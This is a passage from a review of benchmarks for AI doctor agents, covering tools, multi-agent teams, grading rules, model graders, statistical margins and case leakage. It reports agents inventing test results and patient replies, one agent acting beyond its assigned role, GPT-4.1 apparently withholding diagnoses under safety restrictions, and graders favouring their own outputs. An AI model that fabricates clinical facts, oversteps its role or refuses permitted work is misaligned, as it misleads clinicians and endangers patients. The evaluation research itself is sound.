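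The human ratings are better evidence that the team's answers improved. Seven medical experts rated answers to 20 cases without knowing which system wrote them, with two rating each case. A team of three clinician agents from one department scored highest, about four points above Gemini Pro, the best single model. With only 20 cases, the lead is uncertain, and it is far smaller than the increase in CDR.

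### Notebooks and textbooks

AgentClinic has no team of doctors, but Schmidgall and colleagues gave the doctor agent six kinds of help, which they call tools. Three are prompts for step-by-step reasoning: one with no example, one with a worked example and one that asks the model to reflect on its answer. Two others let the model search for information, one in 18 medical textbooks and the other in online sources such as PubMed and Wikipedia. The model decides when to search, and each search uses one of the 20 turns it has for questioning and testing the patient.

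The sixth tool is a notebook that the model keeps from one patient to the next. After each case, the software checks the diagnosis against the correct answer. If the diagnosis is right, the model writes a short lesson from its reasoning, which the software retrieves later for similar patients. One lesson was to "remember that timing and onset of symptoms can provide valuable diagnostic insights". Only a model with the notebook therefore gets feedback on which of its earlier diagnoses were correct. Its score may also depend on the order of the patients.

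The best scores with tools for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 are lower than their main scores without tools, which suggests that the experiments used different cases. The percentages fit the 107 English cases from the language experiment. For example, 56.1% is 60 out of 107 and 43.9% is 47 out of 107. No whole number of cases out of the 215 in the main MedQA set gives either percentage.

| Doctor agent | No tools, 215 cases (%) | No tools, 107 cases (%) | Best score with a tool (%) |
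|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 53.2 | 56.1 (notebook) |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 40.2 | 43.9 (web search) |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 35.5 | 43.0 (notebook) |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0 | 21.4 | 41.1 (notebook or reflection) |

On the smaller set, Claude correctly diagnosed three more patients with its best tool than with none, and GPT-4 diagnosed four more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, especially since each is the best result from six tools. Claude's average accuracy across all six tools was 51.3%, slightly worse than without any.

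Llama 3 gained much more. Its accuracy nearly doubled (the "92%" improvement in the paper's abstract), but this only brought it level with GPT-4 without tools. The notebook and the reflection prompt gave it the same score, although they work very differently. Much of the notebook's apparent benefit may come from getting the model to follow the format, and the same may be true of the gain from the simpler step-by-step prompt.

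GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool. Textbook search lowered its accuracy by 27.1%, which probably means percentage points (29 of 107 cases is 27.1%), a fall from about 36% to 9%. The paper doesn't establish why, but a weak model may waste turns on searches or make mistakes with the extra commands.

### Strong models that work badly together

ClinicalAgent rests on the assumption that the best model for each job will make the best team. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a similar assumption using data from 2,400 hospital patients in a subset of MIMIC-IV, all with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). After setting aside 20 cases to develop the prompts, they used half of the rest to choose models and the other half to test the systems.

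The researchers divided diagnosis into requesting information, interpreting laboratory results and ranking possible diseases. In single-agent systems, one model did all three jobs. In multi-agent systems, three agents worked in sequence, and some teams used the same model for more than one job. The "Best of Breed" team combined the top model for each job: GPT-4o to request information, GPT-4.1 to interpret results and Gemini 2.0 Flash to diagnose.

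| System | Correct diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|
| Best multi-agent system | 77.4 |
| Best single-agent system | 75.6 |
| Best of Breed | 67.7 |

Best of Breed failed mainly at the handoff between agents. GPT-4o sometimes stopped requesting information before it had obtained an essential scan. Gemini then tried to order more tests, which its role didn't allow, and invented the results. This happened in 165 of 1,190 cases, while the best team invented results in five. For the woman with the clot, the first agent might stop after the normal chest X-ray, and the last might then invent a CT scan. If the invented scan showed a clot, the diagnosis would be right, but a system that reached it this way still shouldn't be trusted.

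The best team also used GPT-4o and Gemini but swapped their roles, so that Gemini requested and interpreted the information and GPT-4o made the diagnosis. The poor result therefore had more to do with how the models worked together than with either model's knowledge. It may also be specific to one-way sequences like this one. In AI Hospital's dispute resolution, the central agent can go back to the patient when facts are in doubt.

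In pairwise comparisons of 26 multi-agent systems with 8 single-agent systems, the team diagnosed more accurately 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected if teams made no difference. The best team beat the best single agent by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error, and the larger number of teams gave them more chances at a high score. These results cover only four abdominal diseases, so teams might help more where the range of possible diagnoses is wider.

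### Does a team's gain survive an equal budget?

A team usually makes more model calls than a single doctor agent, so a fair comparison would give the single agent the same amount of computation. For example, a comparison in AI Hospital could have GPT-4 interview each patient three times and merge its own reports. One on ClinicalBench could have a single model answer three times and then choose one diagnosis.

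Liu and colleagues came closest to such a test with self-consistency, a method in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is used. This gave InternVL2 an average of 0.391, barely above its usual 0.386, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain MedChain-Agent's 0.520. Retrieval takes little extra computation, since it adds three cases to the prompt, so its benefit would probably remain if computation were equal. But a single model can use retrieval too, and the comparison doesn't show how much the agents' discussion would add over a single model with the same cases and the same amount of computation.

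*Aegle*, the multi-agent system that Chen and colleagues tested on ClinicalBench, makes at least five model calls for each question it asks the patient when it consults three specialists, compared with one for an ordinary doctor agent. An orchestrator chooses the specialists, each specialist separately suggests questions and additions to the notes, and an aggregator updates the notes and writes the next question. Once the history is complete, the software freezes the facts, and the specialists diagnose independently before the aggregator combines their answers.

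Keeping the specialists separate should make them less likely to copy each other's mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of medical multi-agent systems in which agents reinforced each other's biases and voted down correct minority opinions.

Chen and colleagues ran Aegle, two other agent teams and two single-model reasoning methods on DeepSeek-V3.2. Differences between models therefore can't explain the results, though differences in the amount of computation still could. Aegle produced the best clinical notes of the five, and Chen and colleagues report that it also improved diagnostic accuracy. The fairest single-model baseline for accuracy is DeepSeek-V3.2 with step-by-step reasoning rather than the plain model, which is much weaker.

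Zhan and colleagues, who developed MedCollab, also kept the model the same. Their multi-agent system built on GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone by 11 points on ClinicalBench's full records. That gain is too large to be chance, but it could still depend on extra attempts or a more careful prompt. In the OpenManus study, the agent system's gain over its base model was not statistically significant, even though the system used about ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes).

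In Bedi and colleagues' comparisons on abdominal cases, the multi-agent system was about as accurate as the single agent and cheaper to run 77% of the time. For these cases, cost was a better reason than accuracy to divide the work among agents.

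## How are free-text answers graded, and how reliable are the grades?

A doctor agent answers in its own words, so each benchmark needs a rule for scoring those answers. ClinicalAgent's lead is much larger on CDR than on the experts' ratings, which suggests that an apparent improvement can depend on the grading method.

### One answer under five rules

Suppose a patient's record lists appendicitis and diabetes, and the doctor agent diagnoses appendicitis and gastroenteritis. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is also 1/2. The lists share one of three distinct diseases, so IoU is 1/3.

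| Rule | Score for this answer | Where the four benchmarks use it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no check of the main diagnosis | 1 | AgentClinic's diagnosis; ClinicalBench's preliminary and final diagnoses |
| F1 over the diseases | 0.50 | AI Hospital's second score for diagnosis |
| IoU | 0.33 | MedChain's second-level referral, history-taking and treatment |
| Grade from a language model | 2 or 3 out of 4 | All five parts of AI Hospital's report; MedChain's diagnosis, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
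| Text similarity | Depends on the wording | ClinicalBench's diagnostic basis, differential diagnosis, principle of treatment, treatment plan and imaging diagnosis |

Under AI Hospital's scheme, the answer could earn a 3 ("basically correct") because it includes the urgent illness, or a 2 (partial agreement with errors) because half of it is wrong. The two marks are about 33 points apart on the 0–100 scale. Fan and colleagues tell GPT-4 to write an analysis before it chooses a mark and to consider how important each point is, whereas F1 and IoU treat every disease alike. But the grade then depends on GPT-4's judgement.

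### A wrong treatment in the right words

For ClinicalBench's treatment plans and other free-text answers, Yan and colleagues average three measures of text similarity:

- BLEU counts how many of the answer's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the reference.
- ROUGE, in the version used here, looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.
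- BERTScore uses a small language model to match words with similar meanings.

Suppose the reference plan for the woman with the clot is "Start an intravenous heparin infusion and admit her to hospital." Two models give these answers:

| Answer | Treatment | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Start an intravenous antibiotic infusion and admit her to hospital." | Wrong | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| "She needs inpatient anticoagulation with unfractionated heparin by continuous drip." | Right | 0 | 0.10 |

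The first answer would leave the clot untreated, but nine of its ten words match the reference. The second describes the same treatment as the reference but shares only the word "heparin" with it. BERTScore would narrow the gap between their scores because it can match "drip" with "infusion", but the first answer would probably still score higher.

Yan and colleagues reduced this problem for disease names by standardizing them before comparing texts. They collected synonyms for the 150 diseases from textbooks, encyclopaedias and the 17 models, and had three medical experts check the list. The list doesn't help when two answers describe the same treatment differently.

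The published treatment-plan scores are hard to reconcile with the diagnostic results. GPT-4 had the most correct final diagnoses but came tenth of 17 on the treatment plan, with 29.10. ChatGLM3, which was much worse at diagnosis, came second with 30.88. Claude 3 came first with 31.25, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign of deep medical understanding. But only about two points separate first place from tenth, and a model could gain that much by writing more like a Chinese hospital record.

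### Grading the consultation as well as the diagnosis

AgentClinic grades only the final diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also checks what the doctor agent asked and did. Clinicians wrote its 333 cases, and each case has a hidden scoring key that lists the accepted diagnoses, the topics the agent must ask about (typically four) and the software tools it must use (typically five). The agent uses these tools to take actions such as ordering a laboratory test or referring the patient to a specialist. Some cases also restrict how it may use them. The agent has 32 turns and earns a strict pass only if it meets every requirement.

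The table gives results, in percent, for six of the 31 models. "Must-ask topics" is the average share of these topics that the model covered per case, and "all required tools" is the share of cases in which it used every required tool.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Must-ask topics | All required tools | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 44.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 | 88.0 | 39.3 | 24.3 |
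| Kimi K2.6 | 77.2 | 84.7 | 48.7 | 23.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 35.1 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8 | 76.5 | 53.8 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.4 | 78.3 | 8.7 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.3-Codex diagnosed more patients correctly than Kimi K2.6 but rarely completed the required work, which an accuracy score would not have shown. However, the strict pass rate can make small omissions look like general failure. A model that used each of five required tools 85% of the time would use all five in only 44% of cases (0.85⁵), the same as Claude Opus 5's score.

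The 32-turn limit probably explains some of the omissions too. When Fang and colleagues raised the limit to 45 turns on a sample of 50 cases, Grok 4.7's strict pass rate rose from 22% to 50%. With no limit, it was 30%. The other four models they tested showed no clear gain from extra turns.

The process checks are also quite literal. The software confirms that the agent called a tool with the required name, but doesn't check whether the result was useful. A must-ask topic counts only if the agent asks about it, so if the patient mentions a flight unprompted, an agent that sensibly doesn't ask about travel still loses the point. In one case, the small model Qwen3-4B passed after making incoherent statements to the patient.

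Fang and colleagues had trained that model on 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models. On 50 held-out cases, this first stage of training raised its coverage of must-ask topics from 39.7% to 77.5% and its completion of required tools from 3% to 33%. Its diagnostic accuracy rose less, from 26% to 39%. A model may therefore get low process scores partly because it is unfamiliar with what the scoring key requires.

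MedSP1000's criteria cover more of the consultation, averaging about 15 per case. In one case that Liang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 counselled a pregnant woman about nutrition. It got the information it needed by taking a detailed history of her diet, but then gave only vague warnings, never stated the recommended amount of fish and did not answer her two closing questions. It met three of five criteria for patient care and two of seven for communication.

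In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) report separate scores for diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, treatment and safety. They work for the company that makes Doctorina, the system they tested. On 254 invented cases, Doctorina scored 91.3% for diagnosis but 54.5% for treatment. The diagnosis score requires only one correct diagnosis, while the treatment score is the number of matching items divided by the total number of matching, extra, missing and different items, similar to intersection over union (IoU). Some of the gap therefore comes from the stricter treatment rule.

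Doctorina beat GPT-5 on every clinical score, including diagnosis (91.3% to 86.6%), but the comparison was uneven. GPT-5 received only a two-sentence prompt to imagine being a doctor and make a diagnosis, with no request for treatment. It averaged less than one exchange per patient, compared with nearly 12 for Doctorina. Kozlova and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't establish that Doctorina is better than a properly instructed GPT-5.

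The safety score is even less informative. Doctorina and GPT-5 scored almost the same, passing 253 and 251 cases, and a case also passes if none of its safety conditions apply. A system that rarely recommends treatment could therefore score well.

### How far can model graders be trusted?

Fan and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4's marks in AI Hospital with a physician's. The F1 scores are a partial check on those marks. They rank the seven models in the same order as GPT-4's marks for diagnosis, except that GPT-3.5 and the larger HuatuoGPT-II swap places. GPT-4 came first on both measures, so its own marking can't fully explain its rank. But these are averages, so they don't show how often GPT-4 marked an individual report wrongly.

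AgentClinic's moderator has an easier task, since it only compares two disease names. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the moderator because the role is simpler. Some decisions are still debatable. For example, "venous thromboembolism" covers clots in both the legs and the lungs, so one grader might accept it for pulmonary embolism while another rejects it. The physicians' ratings that Schmidgall and colleagues collected don't show how reliable the moderator's verdicts are, because they concern only the dialogue.

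ClinicalLab gives reason for caution about model graders. GPT-4o and medical experts both rated the same seven systems on fluency, relevance, completeness and medical proficiency.

| System | Experts' score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalAgent, three clinicians from one department | 62.76 | 89.40 |
| ClinicalAgent, one clinician from each of three departments | 59.42 | 85.61 |
| Gemini Pro | 58.84 | 79.61 |
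| ClinicalAgent, one clinician | 57.84 | 82.46 |
| GPT-4 | 55.90 | 90.93 |
| InternLM2 | 54.66 | 85.09 |
| Yi-34B | 52.42 | 86.61 |

The experts ranked two of the three ClinicalAgent versions above all the standalone models, while GPT-4o ranked GPT-4 first. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.04, so GPT-4o's ranking did not predict the experts'. GPT-4o also gave much higher scores, averaging 86 against the experts' 57. The experts rated 20 cases and GPT-4o rated 150, so some of the disagreement could come from the choice of cases. A fairer test would have compared their ratings of the same answers.

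Yan and colleagues suspect self-preference, the tendency of models to give higher scores to answers like their own. This could plausibly explain why GPT-4 came first, but it doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the correlation among the other six systems is still only 0.2. OpenAI's graders also don't always score OpenAI's models highest. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader in AI Hospital, GPT-4 scored below Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3.

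Fang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by giving the same transcripts to different graders. The grader in KlinikeBench decides only whether the doctor agent asked about each must-ask topic, and the other checks stayed the same. The table shows the strict pass rates on 50 cases for four of the eight doctor agents and the average for all eight.

| Grader | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Average of eight |
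|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 26 | 20 | 20 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, repeated | 28 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32 | 32 | 20 | 20 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 15.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 28 | 28 | 18 | 14 | 17.5 |

These results show little sign of self-preference. The Gemini grader gave Gemini 3.8 Flash its lowest score, and the Grok grader scored Grok no higher than the other graders did. Asking only whether the agent raised a topic probably leaves less room for favouritism than asking for a general rating of quality.

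The graders differed in strictness. When Gemini replaced GPT-5.4 mini as grader, GPT-6 Astra lost ten points, or five cases out of 50, and dropped from first place to third. Fang and colleagues report no check of the graders against clinicians, so it isn't clear whether Gemini was too strict or the others too lenient. Grok 4.7's score also changed by four points when the same grader marked the transcripts a second time.

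For MedSP1000, the clinicians' review did cover the grader. Correct grading was one of six aspects they rated, and each aspect received the same number of ratings. Only 2.3% of all ratings were below 4 out of 5, so even if all of these concerned the grader, about 86% of its ratings were still 4 or 5. This is encouraging, but each rating covered a whole run, and a clinician might give a 4 despite a mistake or two on individual criteria.

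In Doctorina MedBench, a language model extracts the diagnoses and treatments from the final answer, with a supporting quotation for each, and fixed formulas then compute most of the score. This limits the grader's discretion and makes mistakes easier to trace, but the extraction can still be wrong. Kozlova and colleagues acknowledge that they never formally validated their grader against independent physicians.

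### Good care that is missing from the record

Even a grader that agreed perfectly with the record could penalize good medical decisions. For example, doctors can treat some uncomplicated cases of appendicitis with antibiotics instead of surgery. If the man with appendicitis had surgery and the doctor agent recommends antibiotics, the agent gets zero for treatment in MedChain, and AI Hospital's Chief Physician would probably give it a low mark too.

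Grading the medical tests an agent orders raises the same problem. AI Hospital grades them on how completely they cover the tests in the patient's record, so a doctor agent that orders a sensible ultrasound instead of the recorded CT scan loses marks, while one that orders every available test may lose none. MedChain's intersection-over-union (IoU) score penalizes both substituting tests and ordering extra ones.

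Newer benchmarks allow more than one good answer. KlinikeBench's clinicians list alternative diagnoses that count as correct. Kozlova and colleagues sort tests into required, acceptable and unexpected ones. For suspected appendicitis, a blood count might be required and an ultrasound acceptable, while a brain scan would be unexpected. The agent gains marks for required tests and loses marks for unexpected ones, while acceptable tests don't affect its score.

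This works only if the people who write the key anticipate the reasonable options. At least two physicians reviewed each Doctorina case, but all of them had ties to the study team, and the researchers didn't fully record the physicians' disagreements. KlinikeBench grades diagnoses flexibly but not tool choices, so a doctor agent that chooses an equally good test under a different name still fails the case.

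## Why are scores so hard to compare?

Settings other than the grading rule can also change a score. In July 2025 results listed on Wizwand, the medical model MedGemma 27B correctly diagnosed 46% of AgentClinic's MIMIC-IV cases. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* later tested a compressed version of the same model, which reached the limit in every AgentClinic case without giving a diagnosis.

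Liu, Carrero and colleagues (a different team from the one behind MedChain) suggest that MedGemma is too small and too narrowly trained for such tasks. This is doubtful, because a model of the same size had earlier completed many of these consultations. Something about the software, the prompts or the compressed version probably stopped MedGemma from finishing.

### What does a score of 1.4% measure?

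Liu, Carrero and colleagues used 214 MedQA cases and 200 MIMIC-IV cases, with a limit of 20 turns. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, supplied the test results and graded the diagnoses. The OpenManus agents all ran on Llama 4 and could use tools such as a web browser.

| Doctor agent | MedQA cases correct (%) | 95% interval | MIMIC-IV cases correct (%) | Tokens per MedQA case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
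| OpenManus, medical prompt and more tool use | 60.3 | 53.6–66.6 | 27.5 | 168,957 |
| OpenManus, medical prompt | 56.5 | 49.8–63.0 | 28.0 | 142,316 |
| Llama 4 | 51.4 | 44.7–58.1 | 21.0 | 14,576 |
| OpenManus, original | 48.1 | 41.5–54.8 | 24.0 | 92,954 |
| Qwen-3 | 37.4 | 31.2–44.0 | 19.5 | 1,873 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.4 | 0.5–4.0 | 1.0 | 16,553 |
| MedGemma | No diagnoses | – | No diagnoses | – |

(The paper's text gives Llama 4 24.0% on the MIMIC-IV cases, but the 21.0% in its table fits the published interval.)

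GPT-4.1 correctly diagnosed three of the 214 MedQA patients (1.4%), while GPT-4, a model two years older, scored 51.6% in the original run. GPT-4.1 did not lack medical knowledge, since the study that tested it also gave it 862 difficult multiple-choice questions, and it scored 28.8%, ahead of Llama 4 with 23.2%.

The results on AgentClinic's image cases show what happened. When GPT-4.1 had the image from the start, 93.3% of its cases ended in a null answer, which means that the model reached the turn limit without giving a diagnosis. AgentClinic counts a null answer as wrong, so its accuracy combines two things:

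accuracy = share of cases finished × share of finished cases diagnosed correctly

GPT-4.1 finished only eight of the 120 image cases and got four right, so its accuracy was 3.3% overall but 50% on the cases it finished. Llama 4 scored 25.0% overall and left fewer than 10% of cases unanswered, so it was right in at most 28% of the cases it finished. These results don't show that GPT-4.1 is better at diagnosis, because eight cases are very few and they may have been the easiest ones.

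Liu, Carrero and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's results to its built-in safety restrictions. If they are right, the 1.4% mostly reflects OpenAI's policy on medical advice. GPT-4.1 might also have discussed a diagnosis without using the required closing phrase. It used slightly more tokens per case than Llama 4, so it was evidently taking part in the consultations. Qwen-3, by contrast, often settled on a diagnosis too early.

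A separate copy of Llama 4 converted the OpenManus agents' output to the format that AgentClinic expects, an advantage that the paper doesn't describe for the single models. The medical prompt also included worked examples. With that prompt and more encouragement to use tools, OpenManus diagnosed 26 more patients correctly than the original version, although both ran on the same model.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an agent obtained the facts behind its diagnosis. In 77 of the 214 MedQA cases (36%), the highest-scoring agent invented a patient's reply or a test result and treated it as fact. The original version did so in 149 cases (70%). These cases were about as likely as the others to end in a correct diagnosis, so the problem would not have shown up in the scores.

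### How many turns should a model have?

The number of null answers depends partly on the turn limit. Schmidgall and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the MedQA cases with five different limits:

| Turn limit | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (%) | 25 | 38 | 52 | 48 | 43 |

The rise from 10 to 20 turns is far too large to be due to chance. The fall from 20 to 30 is less certain, because a nine-point drop is about the margin of error for the difference between two runs of this size. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had trouble with the longer conversations.

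If one paper tested GPT-4 with a limit of 10 turns and another tested Mixtral with a limit of 20, Mixtral would appear to be better, scoring 37% to GPT-4's 25%. Comparing all models at 20 turns avoids this mistake, but it could still favor GPT-4, which did best at that limit out of the five tested. Another model might do best with 30.

Real consultations don't provide an obvious limit either. Schmidgall and colleagues cite research suggesting that a family doctor asks 3.2 questions before reaching a conclusion. But the cited article is titled "Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care", which suggests that the researchers counted questions doctors had about treating their patients, not questions they asked the patients.

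The message limit can also change how the models rank. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), Gumus had four AI agents search the medical literature and answer questions about treatments, normally with a limit of 40 messages per question. In the harder version of the test, which hid the review containing the answer, doubling the limit changed the ranking. Gumus had planned this check in advance, which is better than choosing a limit after seeing the results.

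OpenManus could take up to five reasoning steps within a turn, so a turn limit doesn't make the amount of work equal. Liu, Carrero and colleagues chose five steps after a trial on 20 MedQA cases, in which each case accounted for five percentage points of the score. If those cases were also among the 214 in the main test, OpenManus had a further small advantage.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

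Schmidgall and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the MedQA cases as "62.1% ± 3.3". Readers could easily take this to mean that the true figure is very likely between 58.8% and 65.4%. But 3.3 is one standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score:

√(0.621 × 0.379 / 215) = 0.033

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Claude's interval is therefore ±6.5 points, or about 56% to 69%.

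The difference between two models' scores is even more uncertain, because both scores can vary. The table gives the 95% margin for several comparisons, treating the two scores as independent.

| Comparison on the MedQA cases | Difference (points) | 95% margin | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenBioLLM | 3.8 | ±9.2 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 | 10.5 | ±9.3 | Barely |
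| OpenBioLLM and GPT-4 | 6.7 | ±9.4 | No |
| GPT-4 and Mixtral | 14.5 | ±9.3 | Yes |
| Mixtral and Meditron | 8.0 | ±8.9 | No |
| Llama 3 and Llama 2 | 14.5 | ±5.9 | Yes |

Claude, OpenBioLLM and GPT-4 form a leading group. Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, MedLlama3 and Meditron follow in an uncertain order, and Llama 2 is clearly last. Even Claude's lead over GPT-4 needs some caution, because eleven models make 55 pairs, and two or three pairs would pass this test by chance even if all the models were equally good. On the MIMIC-IV cases, Claude led GPT-4 by 8.9 points, with a margin of error of 9.5. Both results favor Claude, so together they are better evidence than either is alone.

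The ± sign doesn't always mean the same thing in the article. The physicians' "54 ± 28.5" must describe the spread among three people. Claude's score on the image cases is "37.2 ± 2.2", but the standard error for 120 cases would be 4.4. The smaller figure may come from averaging several runs over the same cases. Repeated runs reduce the chance variation in a model's answers, but they don't measure how much its score would change with 120 different patients.

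A paired comparison can detect smaller differences because it uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were 60 such cases among the 215 given to Claude and GPT-4, the margin of error on their 10.5-point difference would shrink from 9.3 points to about 7. If there were 100, it would be about 9. This calculation requires each model's result on every case. Liu, Carrero and colleagues used a paired test and still found no significant difference between their best agent and Llama 4, although the two were 19 patients apart.

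Adding cases reduces the margin of error, but slowly. For two models that score around 50%, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is 13 points with 107 cases, 9.5 with 215 and 3.6 with ClinicalBench's 1,500. Reducing it to five points would take about 770 cases. Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Claude Opus 5 leads KlinikeBench's strict ranking with 29.4%, and Fang and colleagues report 28.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, a difference of two cases out of 333.

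A single run also doesn't show whether a model would succeed with the same patients again. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in electronic health records, therefore gives each model three attempts at each task. GPT-5.5 solved 28% of the tasks all three times, and the next-best models solved 18%. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of simulated online consultations, separates variation in the consultations from variation in the grading. It repeated the consultations for some models and graded the same transcripts three times for others.

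### The same model on different benchmarks

GPT-4 has a diagnosis score on three of the four benchmarks:

| | AI Hospital | AgentClinic, MedQA cases | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score | 29.4 out of 100 | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Language | Chinese | English | Chinese |
| How the model gets the facts | Questions the patient and orders tests | Questions the patient and orders tests | Reads the full record |
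| Model that plays the patient | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | None |
| Marking of the diagnosis | Four-point grade | Right or wrong | Right or wrong |

The last two columns cover different patients, so the 2.6-point difference between them doesn't measure how much reading the full record helps. AI Hospital's 29.4 also isn't a percentage of patients.

Comparing the gap between two models on each benchmark avoids some of these problems, but the gap can also differ between benchmarks. In AI Hospital, o1 beat GPT-4 by 0.9 points. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran both models on AgentClinic's MedQA cases for *Towards Next-Generation Medical Agent*, o1 scored 77.5% and GPT-4 59.2%, a lead of 18 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 120 cases, and a lead that large on 120 cases is very unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the difference between the benchmarks may be that o1 sometimes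 lapsed from Chinese in AI Hospital.

GPT-4's 59.2% in that run is also 7.6 points above its original AgentClinic score. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference.

### The same benchmark in different versions

AgentClinic's MedQA set grew from 107 cases to about 215, and researchers still use both sizes. The English results in the language experiment, the Medmarks rerun and MedDialBench all use the smaller set. GPT-4 scored 40.2% on the 107 English cases and 51.6% on the larger set. If the larger set contains the smaller one, GPT-4 must have diagnosed about 63% of the added cases correctly, and the gap between 40.2% and 63% is too large to attribute to chance.

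The added cases were apparently not easier for every model. GPT-4o scored about the same on both sets, so GPT-4's lead over it is five points in one version and 17 in the other. Something besides the cases may have changed between the experiments. A reader who sees only the name "AgentClinic-MedQA" would not know there were two versions.

The MIMIC-IV cases also come in more than one version. Schmidgall and colleagues used GPT-4 to prepare the case files, while Liu, Carrero and colleagues describe files prepared with Llama 4. Two models can include different details from the same record, which could be one reason the best system in the later study scored 28.0%, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earlier 42.9%.

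MedChain's published scores changed between versions of the paper. For the five models in the first version, the revision reports diagnosis scores that are 0.02 to 0.04 lower and the same scores for the other stages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's diagnosis score fell from 0.460 to 0.421, which reduced its lead over GPT-4o-mini from 0.019 to 0.003. A language model grades this stage, so the researchers may have graded the answers again. Quoting a MedChain score without saying which version it comes from can mislead readers.

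The supporting models can also affect scores. GPT-4's accuracy varied with the model that played the patient, and the model that returns test results can have an effect too. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared real laboratory results with results generated by a language model. Suppose the woman with the clot had an unexpectedly normal D-dimer. A simulator given her diagnosis might report a raised one, because that is typical of the disease. The simulator turned 61% of such unusual normal results into typical abnormal ones when it was given the diagnosis and the patient's full history, compared with 39% when it was given only the chief complaint.

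Changes like these matter only if the doctor agent uses the results. A smaller agent in the same audit diagnosed 20.7% of patients correctly with real results, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none. Someone who tested only this agent would wrongly conclude that the simulator makes no difference.

Scores can depend even on how a benchmark responds when the doctor agent requests a test result that isn't in the patient's record. *ClinVerse* (2026) normally predicts the missing result from the rest of the record. When its researchers instead told the agent that no result was available, diagnostic accuracy rose. They suggest that which results are missing may offer clues about the disease, since doctors order tests according to what they suspect.

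### Overlapping and leaked cases

AI Hospital and MedChain both use cases from iiYi, but neither paper mentions checking for overlap. MedChain uses 12,163 of the site's more than 20,000 records, so if AI Hospital's 506 records are a random selection from the same collection, roughly 300 of them are also in MedChain. The true number could be higher, because both teams removed incomplete records and so tended to keep the same ones.

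Liu and colleagues set aside 70% of MedChain's cases for training, and by the same estimate these would include more than 200 of AI Hospital's test cases. A model trained on them could score well in AI Hospital because it had already seen the answers. The same risk applies to *medIKAL* (2024), which built a third collection from the site. Matching the records by their text would show how many cases the collections share.

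Models may also have seen test cases during their general training. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) looked for signs of this in MedQA and two other sets of exam questions by showing 14 models only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen many of the questions. However, some answer choices are distinctive enough for a model to infer the question, so reconstructing it doesn't prove that the model had seen it.

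The models were about as accurate on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of their high exam scores. Removing the answer choices had a much larger effect, lowering average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. This test had no simulated patient or turn limit, which supports the suspicion that much of the drop from MedQA to AgentClinic comes from losing the choices.

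Another approach is to use cases newer than the model. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases published after their training data ended, by about four points at most. This could be because the models had seen some of the older cases, their medical knowledge was out of date, or the newer cases were harder. Leaks might have a larger effect on other benchmarks, but on this evidence they are a smaller problem than null answers, which reduced GPT-4.1's score almost to zero.

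### Proposals for a common standard

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that a benchmark should score the whole course of a case. They propose three measures:

- **Action appropriateness:** whether the agent takes sensible steps at the right time.
- **Process safety:** whether it avoids dangerous steps and omissions, such as recommending a drug without checking whether the patient can take it.
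- **Resource stewardship:** whether it avoids unnecessary tests, referrals and costs.

Expert panels would define a range of acceptable actions for each case, rather than a single correct path, and update that range as medical practice changes. For the woman with the clot, an ultrasound of the leg and a CT scan of the lungs might both be acceptable first tests, but an agent that gave a blood thinner without asking about bleeding would fail on safety.

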